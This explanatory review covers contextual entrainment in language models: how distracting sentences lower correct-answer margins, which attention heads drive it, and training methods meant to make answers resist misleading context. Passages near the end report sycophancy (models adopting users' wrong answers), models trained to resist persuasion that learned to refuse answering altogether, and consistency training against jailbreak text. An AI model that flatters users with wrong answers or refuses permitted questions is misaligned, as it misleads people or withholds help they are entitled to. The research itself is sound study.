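Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, used only true distracting sentences. One prompt is "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is", and the correct continuation is "Beijing". The first sentence is out-of-scope context, like "Leibniz wrote the *Theodicy*", and it repeats the form of the question.

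They measured Llama-3.1-8B's preference for the correct answer over the distracting one. For a prompt *x*, the margin is

$$M(x) = \ell(\text{correct} \mid x) - \ell(\text{distracting} \mid x),$$

and the attack drop is the amount by which the added sentence reduces it:

$$D = M(\text{question alone}) - M(\text{sentence and question}).$$

A prompt counted as affected if the model preferred the correct answer without the added sentence and the drop was at least 0.5. The test covered 19 types of relation in four families. All answers were single tokens, so their logits were directly comparable.

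| Family | Example | Prompts tested | Affected (%) | Mean drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Association | A country and its capital | 480 | 91.9 | 3.92 |
| Attribute | A banana and its colour | 600 | 48.8 | 2.69 |
| Part and whole | A finger and a hand | 600 | 82.0 | 4.77 |
| Taxonomy | A sparrow and birds | 600 | 82.7 | 3.60 |
| All | | 2,280 | 75.5 | 3.86 |

A drop of 3.86 reduces the odds of the correct answer against the distracting one by a factor of about 47. The overall mean matches the four family means only if each is weighted by its number of affected prompts, so it evidently excludes the quarter of prompts where the sentence had little effect or helped, or where the model already preferred the wrong answer. The threshold has a fairly small effect on how many prompts qualify, since 1,590, or 70%, still do if the minimum drop is 1.0.

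The repeated sentence form may account for some of the effect. When a text contains A followed by B and A appears again, attention heads called induction heads make B more likely. Here, "The capital of … is" works like the repeated A, and "Tokyo" is the B. Contextual entrainment doesn't need this repetition, as the random words showed, but these prompts combine both influences. A fact worded differently might have less effect.

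### A weaker answer and a changed answer

A large drop in an answer's lead doesn't necessarily change which answer the model gives. Suppose that Newton and Leibniz are the only possible answers, and that true sentences about Leibniz reduce Newton's logit lead by 4. The table compares a model that starts with a lead of 8 with one that starts with a lead of 3. At a temperature of 0.7, the software divides each logit by 0.7 before calculating the probabilities.

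| | Lead of 8 | Lead of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of "Newton" in one response, no context | 99.999% | 98.6% |
| Chance of "Newton" in all 30 responses, no context | 99.97% | 66% |
| Lead after a drop of 4 | 4 | −1 |
| Chance of "Newton" in one response, with context | 99.7% | 19% |

Both models lose the same amount, but only the second usually changes its answer. The first becomes much less certain, but its accuracy score would barely change.

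Zheng and Shi's 75.5% is the share of prompts on which a true sentence measurably weakened the model's preference for the correct answer. It is not a lure rate, because they report margins and not how many answers changed.

### Switching off 80 heads

Zheng and Shi used a similar search to rank the heads and then switched off the top 80, about 8% of the total. Their measure of success is the share of the lost margin that comes back:

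$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{M_{\text{heads off}}(\text{sentence and question}) - M(\text{sentence and question})}{D}.$$

If a margin falls from 8 to 4 and switching off the heads raises it to 7, the recovery is 0.75. A value above 1 means the margin is wider than it was before the distracting sentence was added.

| 80 heads switched off | Average recovery |
|---|---|
| Selected using all 19 relations | 1.46 |
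| Selected using only the relation tested | 1.40 |
| Selected using relations from the same family | 1.31 |
| Heads that the single-relation searches rarely selected | 0.08 |
| Random heads | −0.09 |

The results for the random heads show that the benefit doesn't come from just any damage to the model. The effect is spread over many heads, since the top 20 from the search on all relations gave a recovery of only 0.21, while the top 40 gave 0.72.

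The recovery is above 1, as it was for Niu and colleagues. Zheng and Shi list a "clean harm" of −0.99 for the 80 shared heads, which seems to mean that switching them off widened the margin by about one logit even without a distracting sentence. With the sentence, the margin widened by 4.90. Subtracting the general widening leaves 3.91, close to the average drop, so most of the excess may be a general boost to correct answers, unrelated to the distracting fact.

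A less disruptive experiment supports a lower estimate. Zheng and Shi ran each question alone and saved the output of the 80 heads at the answer position. They then added the distracting sentence and ran the prompt again, substituting the saved outputs. This restored 60.4% of the lost margin over 100 prompts, compared with 6.5% when they did the same for rarely selected heads. The 80 heads seem to account for more than half of the effect, but not all.

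Zheng and Shi found much more overlap between the entrainment heads for different relations than Niu and colleagues, who had concluded that the heads are specific to each relation because every search found a different set. Of the 80 heads selected using all relations, 75 also appeared in the top 80 for at least one single relation. The two searches shared about 33 heads on average, compared with 6 expected by chance. Heads selected for an unrelated family widened the margin by 2.80, compared with 4.72 for heads selected for the relation tested. The pattern was similar in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. A model apparently has a common set of heads for this behaviour, with others that matter more for particular relations.

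### From single tokens to whole answers

A change in one token's logit matters to users only if it changes what the model writes. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* reports the free-form answers that six of its 26 models gave after a true fact about something else ("Paris is part of France" before a question about Tokyo) or a false fact about the subject of the question ("Tokyo is part of France"). The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Base models are trained only to continue text, while instruction-tuned models are trained further to respond to requests.

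| Model | No context | True fact | False statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 79.4 | 44.7 | 22.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 79.2 | 73.0 | 55.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base | 57.0 | 7.6 | 29.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | 80.8 | 74.3 | 69.0 |
| Mistral-7B, base | 67.4 | 54.4 | 38.1 |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 80.8 | 81.4 | 64.6 |

True facts in the context lowered the instruction-tuned models' accuracy by at most 7 percentage points, while false statements lowered it by 12 to 24. The base models lost far more, but some of these losses may not be switches to a rival answer. Repeating a model's own earlier answer as the context also lowered accuracy in two of the six models, by 28 points in the instruction-tuned Gemma. Some models may have continued the prompt in a form that didn't contain the expected answer.

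This study also identified shared heads, defined here as those the mask switched off for at least 8 of 16 relations. They made up 2% to 4% of each model's heads. Switching them off roughly halved the tendency to repeat the context sentence. Accuracy after a true fact rose from 60.7% to 64.5% on average, and accuracy without context fell by 2.3 points.

Applying a separate mask for each relation almost eliminated the models' tendency to repeat the context sentence. But the altered models were still less accurate after a true fact (62.1%) than without context (70.7%). This gap of about 9 points is roughly half the original 17. Repetition therefore can't explain all the wrong answers, though the masks may have damaged the models in ways that complicate the comparison.

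### The effect of model size

*Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measures contextual entrainment in two older families of base models, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia. Its false sentences, such as "The capital of Germany is Munich", are about the subject of the question itself, unlike those of Niu and colleagues. The table compares the smallest Cerebras-GPT model (111 million parameters) with the largest (13 billion).

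| Context | Drop in the correct answer's lead, smallest | Drop, largest | Lead left, smallest | Lead left, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related and true | 5.71 | 0.55 | −4.09 | 4.37 |
| False, about the question | 6.50 | 1.07 | −5.53 | 1.03 |
| Irrelevant and true | 2.97 | 4.44 | 3.33 | 5.96 |
| Random word | 0.73 | 2.18 | 5.54 | 8.24 |

False statements raised the wrong answer's logit by 9.69 in the smallest model and 2.30 in the largest. The effect of random words grew with model size, from 0.82 to 1.97. Kukreja and colleagues suggest that larger models are better both at copying from context and at filtering out content that conflicts with their stored knowledge. Filtering wouldn't apply to random words, so only the stronger copying would change their effect.

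The second trend is less worrying than it sounds. A random word reduces the correct answer's lead more in a large model, but the last two columns show that the large model starts with a larger lead and still has a larger one afterwards. The random word is also an implausible answer, such as "Telescope" for the capital of Germany. The first row is the relevant one for true facts about a rival, and there the drop nearly disappears as models get larger.

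Newer models only partly fit this pattern. In the sentence-level study, larger models were less prone to repeat true sentences but slightly more prone to repeat false ones. Context also had a greater effect on how they treated other sentences about a similar topic. Larger models may depend less on repeated words and more on the meaning of what they read, which might explain why they were not clearly harder to mislead in the tests of Xu and colleagues or in MisleadQA.

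### Effects on words that never appeared

Contextual entrainment can explain a rival's gain only when the prompt contains the rival's name, so it doesn't fully explain one of Niu and colleagues' examples. After the false sentence "The capital city of Germany is Moscow", they asked Llama-3.1-8B for the capital of Nigeria. Moscow ranked fourth among the possible next tokens, but Berlin, which the prompt never mentioned, ranked second. Switching off the entrainment heads sent both cities below fiftieth place, so these heads seem to promote related ideas as well as exact words from the prompt.

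Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied such cases systematically in *Stochastic Chameleons*. In one example, they put "Honda Civic, produced by Honda" before a question about the original language of *A Secret*. This changed Llama-3 8B's answer from "French" to "Japanese", a word that was not in the prompt. Cheng and colleagues propose that the model first determines the class of the answer, here a language, and then combines that class with a feature of the context, here Honda's country.

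Researchers examined 500 answers that had entered a model's top three only after the context was added. Of these, 71% belonged to the right class and reflected an identifiable feature of the context. The researchers then prevented two layers of Llama-3 from using the context in 1,000 cases where a context-based answer had ranked first. In 465 of these cases, the model switched to an answer based on the question. The same behaviour was almost as common in the 70-billion-parameter version.

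These results are weaker evidence about well-known facts, because Llama-3 8B answered only 47.2% of the questions correctly without context. The added sentences changed 38.3% of its answers but lowered accuracy by only 4 points, so most of the changes either replaced one wrong answer with another or were offset by wrong answers becoming correct.

Related research finds a similar influence in prompts that have no correct answer. *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (Gonen, Blevins and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "semantic leakage" for the effect of irrelevant ideas in a prompt on what a model writes. *Guilt by Association* (Chen, West and Gonen, 2026) tested whether the irrelevant idea and the completion have to concern the same person. In prompts such as "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is", all nine models gave completions closer in meaning to the irrelevant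 idea more often than chance would predict. Four did so more when the prompt named two people than when it named one.

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) identifies separate attention heads for copying exact tokens and for copying meanings. The heads that copy meanings are important for tasks such as translation, and a description of Leibniz could interfere through them even if it didn't name him.

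MisleadQA gives another reason to doubt that repeated tokens explain the whole effect. Wang and colleagues' misleading contexts contained an amount such as "$5.15" but not its option letter, so a model had to match the amount to its letter before it could choose the misleading option.

### Two explanations compared

Xu and colleagues explain resistance by what a model knows about the right answer, while contextual entrainment explains interference by what the prompt contains. The two accounts are compatible. For any question,

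$$\text{lead with context} = \text{lead without context} - \text{drop},$$

and the correct answer stays ahead of the rival as long as the result is above zero. Entrainment helps to determine the drop. Knowledge of Newton's life could increase the lead that "Newton" starts with, reduce the drop, or do both.

The two accounts differ most clearly in these predictions:

| Situation | If repetition explains the result | If surrounding knowledge explains it |
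|---|---|---|
| A random word appears in the prompt | The word becomes more probable | No specific prediction |
| Two answers start with the same lead, but the model knows more about one | Both are equally likely to survive the same mention | The one with more surrounding knowledge survives more often |
| The prompt describes the rival without naming it | The rival gains little | Surrounding knowledge still protects the right answer |

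The random-word results are evidence that repetition plays a role, and the cases of Berlin and "Japanese" show that repeated words aren't the only influence. Neither finding establishes that surrounding knowledge protects an answer. Xu and colleagues' comparison of answers by Neighbour-Consistency Belief (NCB) score doesn't establish it either, because a test that only counts answers as right or wrong can't distinguish an answer that started with a larger lead from one whose lead dropped less.

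A more direct experiment would use questions that a model answers correctly 30 times out of 30 and vary whether the context names the rival, describes him, or does both:

| Context before the *Principia* question | Names Leibniz? | Gives information about him? |
|---|---|---|
| "Leibniz." | Yes | No |
| "Leibniz came from Leipzig." | Yes | Yes |
| "The court of Hanover employed a philosopher from Leipzig who designed a calculating machine." | No | Yes |
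| "The Danube flows into the Black Sea." | No | No |

Researchers would first check that the model can identify Leibniz from the description, then measure Newton's lead after each context. If repeating the name causes the interference, the description should have about as little effect as the sentence about the Danube. If the description lowers the lead nearly as much as the sentence with the name, the meaning of the context matters more than the repeated word.

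Researchers could use the same measurements to test the theory of Xu and colleagues by comparing questions with equal starting leads but different NCB scores. A smaller drop for the high-scoring questions would be evidence that surrounding knowledge protects an answer directly. If the drops were equal, the score would be useful mainly as an indirect measure of the lead.

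## Attempts to make answers resist misleading context

Asking a model to reconsider and switching off some of its attention heads both leave its weights unchanged. Xu and colleagues also tried a method that changes the weights, Structure-Aware Training, which teaches a model a new fact and then trains it to give the same answer whatever text comes before the question.

### Structure-Aware Training step by step

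Suppose that a model can't say who wrote the *Principia*. The method then works as follows:

1. The researchers train the model on many rewordings of the question and answer until it usually answers "Newton".
2. They make two copies of this model. The teacher's weights stay frozen, while the student's weights can change.
3. The teacher receives the question alone and gives each possible answer a probability.
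4. The student receives the same question after some other text. This is either neighbour text, such as a passage about Newton's time at Cambridge and the Royal Mint, or general text from a large collection of web pages.
5. A training program adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

The program minimises a loss, which measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. Write *x* for the question, *c* for the added text, *y* for a possible answer and *C* for the pairs of text and question in a training batch. With *P*<sub>*T*</sub> for the teacher's probabilities and *P*<sub>*S*</sub> for the student's, the loss is

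$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{(c,x)\in C}\;\sum_{y} P_T(y \mid x)\,\ln\frac{P_T(y \mid x)}{P_S(y \mid c, x)}.$$

The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. It is zero when they match. If the teacher gives Newton 95% and Leibniz 5%, the loss for one pair depends on the student's probabilities like this:

| Student's probabilities after the added text | Loss |
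|---|---|
| Newton 60%, Leibniz 40% | 0.333 |
| Newton 90%, Leibniz 10% | 0.017 |
| Newton 95%, Leibniz 5% | 0 |
| Newton 99%, Leibniz 1% | 0.041 |

The loss rises again in the last row because the student has become more confident than the teacher. The formula doesn't include the correct answer, so if the teacher had wrongly learned "Leibniz", the same training would teach the student to keep answering "Leibniz".

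A language model writes each added neighbour passage from the neighbour questions about the fact, and is instructed to support the right answer and never contradict it. The student model is therefore not deliberately trained to resist true facts about a rival or false claims. If it resists them afterwards, it must have learned the fact more firmly or come to rely less on the text before a question.

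### Results on 100 new facts

Xu and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, using 100 facts from their dataset that the model had got wrong. They compared it with two ordinary ways of teaching facts, each with 10,000 generated examples. Answer-based augmentation rewords the question and answer, while knowledge-based augmentation uses supporting text about the fact to produce more detailed questions and answers.

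The table gives the percentage of correct answers. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and GSM8K is a set of school arithmetic problems.

| Test | Before training | Answer-based | Knowledge-based | Structure-Aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 facts, no interference | 4.8 | 92.4 | 85.4 | 93.0 |
| With interference from peers | 8.2 | 20.1 | 31.0 | 58.1 |
| With interference from documents | 4.6 | 41.6 | 35.7 | 63.0 |
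| Average with interference | 6.4 | 30.9 | 33.4 | 60.6 |
| MMLU | 72.8 | 82.9 | 81.1 | 80.1 |
| GSM8K | 91.7 | 91.5 | 88.8 | 91.0 |

Structure-Aware Training did best under both kinds of interference. It beat knowledge-based augmentation by an average of 27 points, with a margin of error of about 13 points if each fact counts as a single pass or fail. The model still lost about a third of its accuracy. As in the main stress test, the table doesn't separate true facts about a rival from false claims.

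The student did only slightly worse on general benchmarks than the answer-based model it started from, losing 2.8 points on MMLU and half a point on GSM8K. The 10-point rise in MMLU after answer-based training is odd, since 100 trivia facts can't teach that much. The training may have changed how the model formats its answers.

Xu and colleagues summarise the benefit as a reduction in "performance degradation" of approximately 30% compared with the best baseline. Their figures allow several readings:

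| Reading | Compared with answer-based | Compared with knowledge-based |
|---|---|---|
| Higher accuracy under interference, in points | 29.7 | 27.2 |
| Higher accuracy under interference, relative | 96% | 81% |
| Smaller fall from accuracy without interference, in points | 29.1 | 19.6 |
| Smaller fall from accuracy without interference, relative | 47% | 38% |

The reduction comes close to 30 only when measured in percentage points. "Reduces degradation by 30%" usually means a relative reduction, and in relative terms the method did better than the summary suggests.

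The student and the baseline models were not trained equally. The baselines went through 10,000 examples three times, while the student went through 30,000 examples once. Each processed 30,000 examples, but the student's were more varied. The student also started from the answer-based model, so it had twice as much training in total. A fairer baseline would be the answer-based model trained on another 30,000 examples without added text.

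The experiment also doesn't establish that neighbour text matters, because Xu and colleagues report results only for neighbour text combined with general text from unrelated web pages. If the general text alone worked as well, the gain would have little to do with surrounding knowledge. They also don't report whether the trained model answers the neighbour questions better, which would be the most direct check on the theory behind the method.

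One of the document prompts may also have favoured the student. It contains true neighbour facts about the right answer, and the student's training passages came from the same kind of facts. This can't explain the whole gain, because the gain was larger with peers, whose messages don't include those facts.

### Training on altered passages

Another approach trains a model to tell a useful passage from a similar one that doesn't apply. Kachuee, Gollapudi and colleagues (2025) used it at Meta in *PRISMRAG* to improve answers based on retrieved documents. They started with questions whose answers appear in a known passage and had a language model write a distractor by altering the people, places or times in that passage.

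Suppose the question is "Which team won the 2023 final in Paris?" The distractor might describe a 2022 final in Lyon with a different winner. Both passages answer the vaguer question "Which team won the final?", but only the original answers the full one. The researchers used another prompt to rate each distractor from 1 to 5 for relevance, power to confuse and similarity of format. They kept those that scored at least 4 and allowed up to five attempts. They then trained Llama-3.1-70B on the question with both passages.

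The altered passages resemble out-of-scope context, since the date or place shows that they don't apply. But their contents are invented rather than true facts about something else. The right passage is also always present, and models in MisleadQA already coped well with true out-of-scope statements when it was.

Only 2,589 of the 10,342 training examples contained these distractors. The rest taught the model to plan its reasoning before answering. Kachuee and colleagues measured the result with a factuality score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with refusals counted as zero. Across 12 question sets, the average score rose from 78.4% to 83.8%. A technical support set, where the score rose from 58% to 82%, contributed 2 of those 5.4 points. On a financial reports set, the score fell from 83% to 71%.

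To isolate the effect of the distractors, the researchers trained the model without them and tested it on 643 questions from CRAG, a benchmark for retrieval systems. The full training raised the score from 34.2% to 39.2%. Training without distractors raised it to 37.0%, or 36.1% if we recalculate it from the rates of correct and wrong answers in the same table. The distractors therefore seem to account for 2 or 3 points, a difference small enough to be partly due to chance.

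The training also made the model more reluctant to answer from memory. On SimpleQA questions without any documents, the results changed as follows:

| | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | No answer (%) | Correct among attempted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.0 | 35.9 | 44.1 | 36 |
| After training | 14.0 | 22.0 | 64.0 | 39 |

The model gave far fewer wrong answers, but its accuracy on the questions it attempted hardly rose. Telling a model to use only applicable context had a similar effect in tests by Wang and colleagues, reducing wrong answers mainly by increasing abstentions. A developer can leave out that instruction when a user wants an answer from the model's memory, but behaviour learned in training stays with the model.

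### When the added text is right

The loss in Structure-Aware Training is lowest when the added text has no effect on the answer. That is good if the text is about Leibniz's career, but harmful if it corrects a mistake.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge this danger in their ethical statement, writing that people could misuse the method to reinforce incorrect information or biases "against corrective external evidence". Even without misuse, the method may protect wrong answers as well as correct ones, and the trained model still got the 100 facts wrong about 7% of the time. Xu and colleagues don't report a test in which the context corrects a wrong answer.

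Structure-Aware Training is a form of consistency training, which teaches a model to respond the same way with and without some added text. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and Kurzeja (2025) used consistency training to make Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash less sensitive to leading questions and to text designed to bypass its safety training.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, tested whether consistency training also makes models less likely to follow correct hints. They trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with four versions of the method, using hints such as "I believe the answer is B". They then added hints to questions the models had answered wrongly without one, pointing to either the right option or a different wrong option. Before training, the models followed each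 kind of hint more than half the time. Training reduced both rates by about the same amount. Depending on the model and method, the drop for correct hints was between 2 points smaller and 7 points larger than the drop for wrong ones.

Gupta and colleagues note that a model can satisfy any of the four training objectives by ignoring the hint. They tried to prevent this by using correct answers as training targets, including on questions where the hint was right and the model's own answer was wrong. This mostly weakened the models' resistance to wrong hints and did not make them selective about which hints they followed.

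Two of their other results are relevant to Structure-Aware Training. The researchers trained the models on their own answers without any hints, a control missing from Xu and colleagues' study. In Gemma, this alone produced two thirds of the benefit of the version most like Structure-Aware Training, but it made Llama follow hints more. The benefit also depended on where the hint appeared. One version reduced Llama's following of wrong hints by 82% when the hint came before the answer options, as in training, but by only 17% when a similarly strong hint came after them. Xu and colleagues' training put the added text before the question, but one of their stress-test prompts, in which peers give a false answer, puts it after the question. It is unclear whether the results for peers cover only that prompt, so they don't show how well the protection works when the added text follows the question.

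Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained four open models to keep correct answers when a user objected without giving evidence, and tested each on four sets of questions. They also tested whether the models corrected wrong answers after reading a reference note that supported the correct answer. They used notes because a bare hint is poor evidence even when it is right, so a model should arguably ignore it. The training reduced unjustified changes in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, but in 9 of those 12 the models also became worse at correcting wrong answers after reading a note. For Llama-3.1-8B on a set of fact-checking questions, unjustified changes fell by 33 points and justified corrections fell by 54.

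Training on both goals together helped, but in 7 of the 16 combinations it still failed to improve both. The two kinds of change are also linked without this kind of training. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that models that adopt a user's wrong answers more often also adopt correct ones more often, with a correlation of 0.90 among open models.

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, had more success with balanced training. They had two small models debate trivia questions and scored each reply by how many correct answers it led to. They then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring of two replies, using equal numbers of cases where the model should keep its answer and cases where it should change it. For comparison, they also trained models only on the cases where the model should keep its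 answer.

| Model and training | Kept a correct answer (%) | Accepted a correction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no extra training | 27.1 | 59.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, resist only | 54.7 | 19.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, balanced | 61.7 | 60.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, no extra training | 54.5 | 61.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, resist only | 50.7 | 13.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, balanced | 80.4 | 68.7 |

Resist-only training made both models reject most corrections. It didn't even help the larger model keep its correct answers, perhaps because in some training runs the model learned to refuse to answer questions at all.

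Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then predicted with 96% accuracy whether the balanced 8B model would change its answer, using only the probabilities that the model gave to its own answer and to the alternative. A model that relies on these probabilities will reject an implausible alternative. It is more vulnerable to misleading entities, which researchers choose for their plausibility, and it may reject a true correction to which it gives a low probability.

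### Rewarding changes that the evidence supports

Several of the researchers who developed Structure-Aware Training later studied when a model should change its answer. For *When Should Models Change Their Minds?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built two puzzles in which a program can work out the correct answer after every message. In one, the model receives sets of three numbers, with each set labelled as fitting or not fitting a hidden rule, and must list all the candidate rules that remain possible. In the other, it must list the faults that could explain the readings from an electrical circuit.

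The puzzles test for three kinds of failure:

- Failed Stay: new messages only repeat what the model could already infer, but it gives a wrong list.
- Failed Update: a message corrects an earlier piece of evidence, but the model doesn't revise its list correctly.
- Failed Isolation: the model gives the right list without irrelevant text and a wrong one with it. The irrelevant text may appeal to authority, agree with the model's own earlier prediction or create time pressure.

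The researchers compared reinforcement learning with a prompt that explains how to track the evidence. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The reward is the number of candidates on both the model's list and the correct list, divided by the number on at least one of them. If three rules remain possible and the model lists two of them plus a wrong one, the reward is 2/4, or 0.5.

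The table gives the failure rates for the number puzzle as percentages. They are high partly because the researchers tried each case several times and counted it as a failure if any attempt failed.

| Model and method | Failed Stay | Failed Update | Failed Isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no help | 99 | 98 | 97 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompt | 79 | 80 | 95 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reinforcement learning | 0 | 2 | 20 |
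| Qwen3.5-9B, no help | 47 | 60 | 84 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, prompt | 49 | 69 | 81 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reinforcement learning | 6 | 8 | 19 |

The prompt helped the older model somewhat but made the newer one worse at updating. Reinforcement learning reduced all three failures in both models, and it improved resistance to irrelevant text even though the training examples contained no such text. The benefits partly carried over from one puzzle to the other. After training on the number puzzle, Qwen2.5-7B's failure rates on the circuit puzzle were 6%, 28% and 35%, compared with 97% to 99% before.

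These models learned to update their answers as well as to resist misleading context because repeating an old list earns the full reward only while the evidence still supports it. In Structure-Aware Training, by contrast, the student always does best by matching the answer the teacher gave without the text.

It is uncertain whether this success would extend to factual questions. The puzzles provide all the relevant evidence in the prompt and define what counts as evidence, so the model has no stored answer to weigh against a document. When asked who wrote the *Principia*, it would have to recognise for itself that Leibniz's birthplace is irrelevant and that a reliable record of the book's authorship is relevant. Xu, Xu and colleagues note that real conversations mix corrections with preferences, doubts and emotional cues, and that a model that filters out too much may stop responding to legitimate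 feedback.
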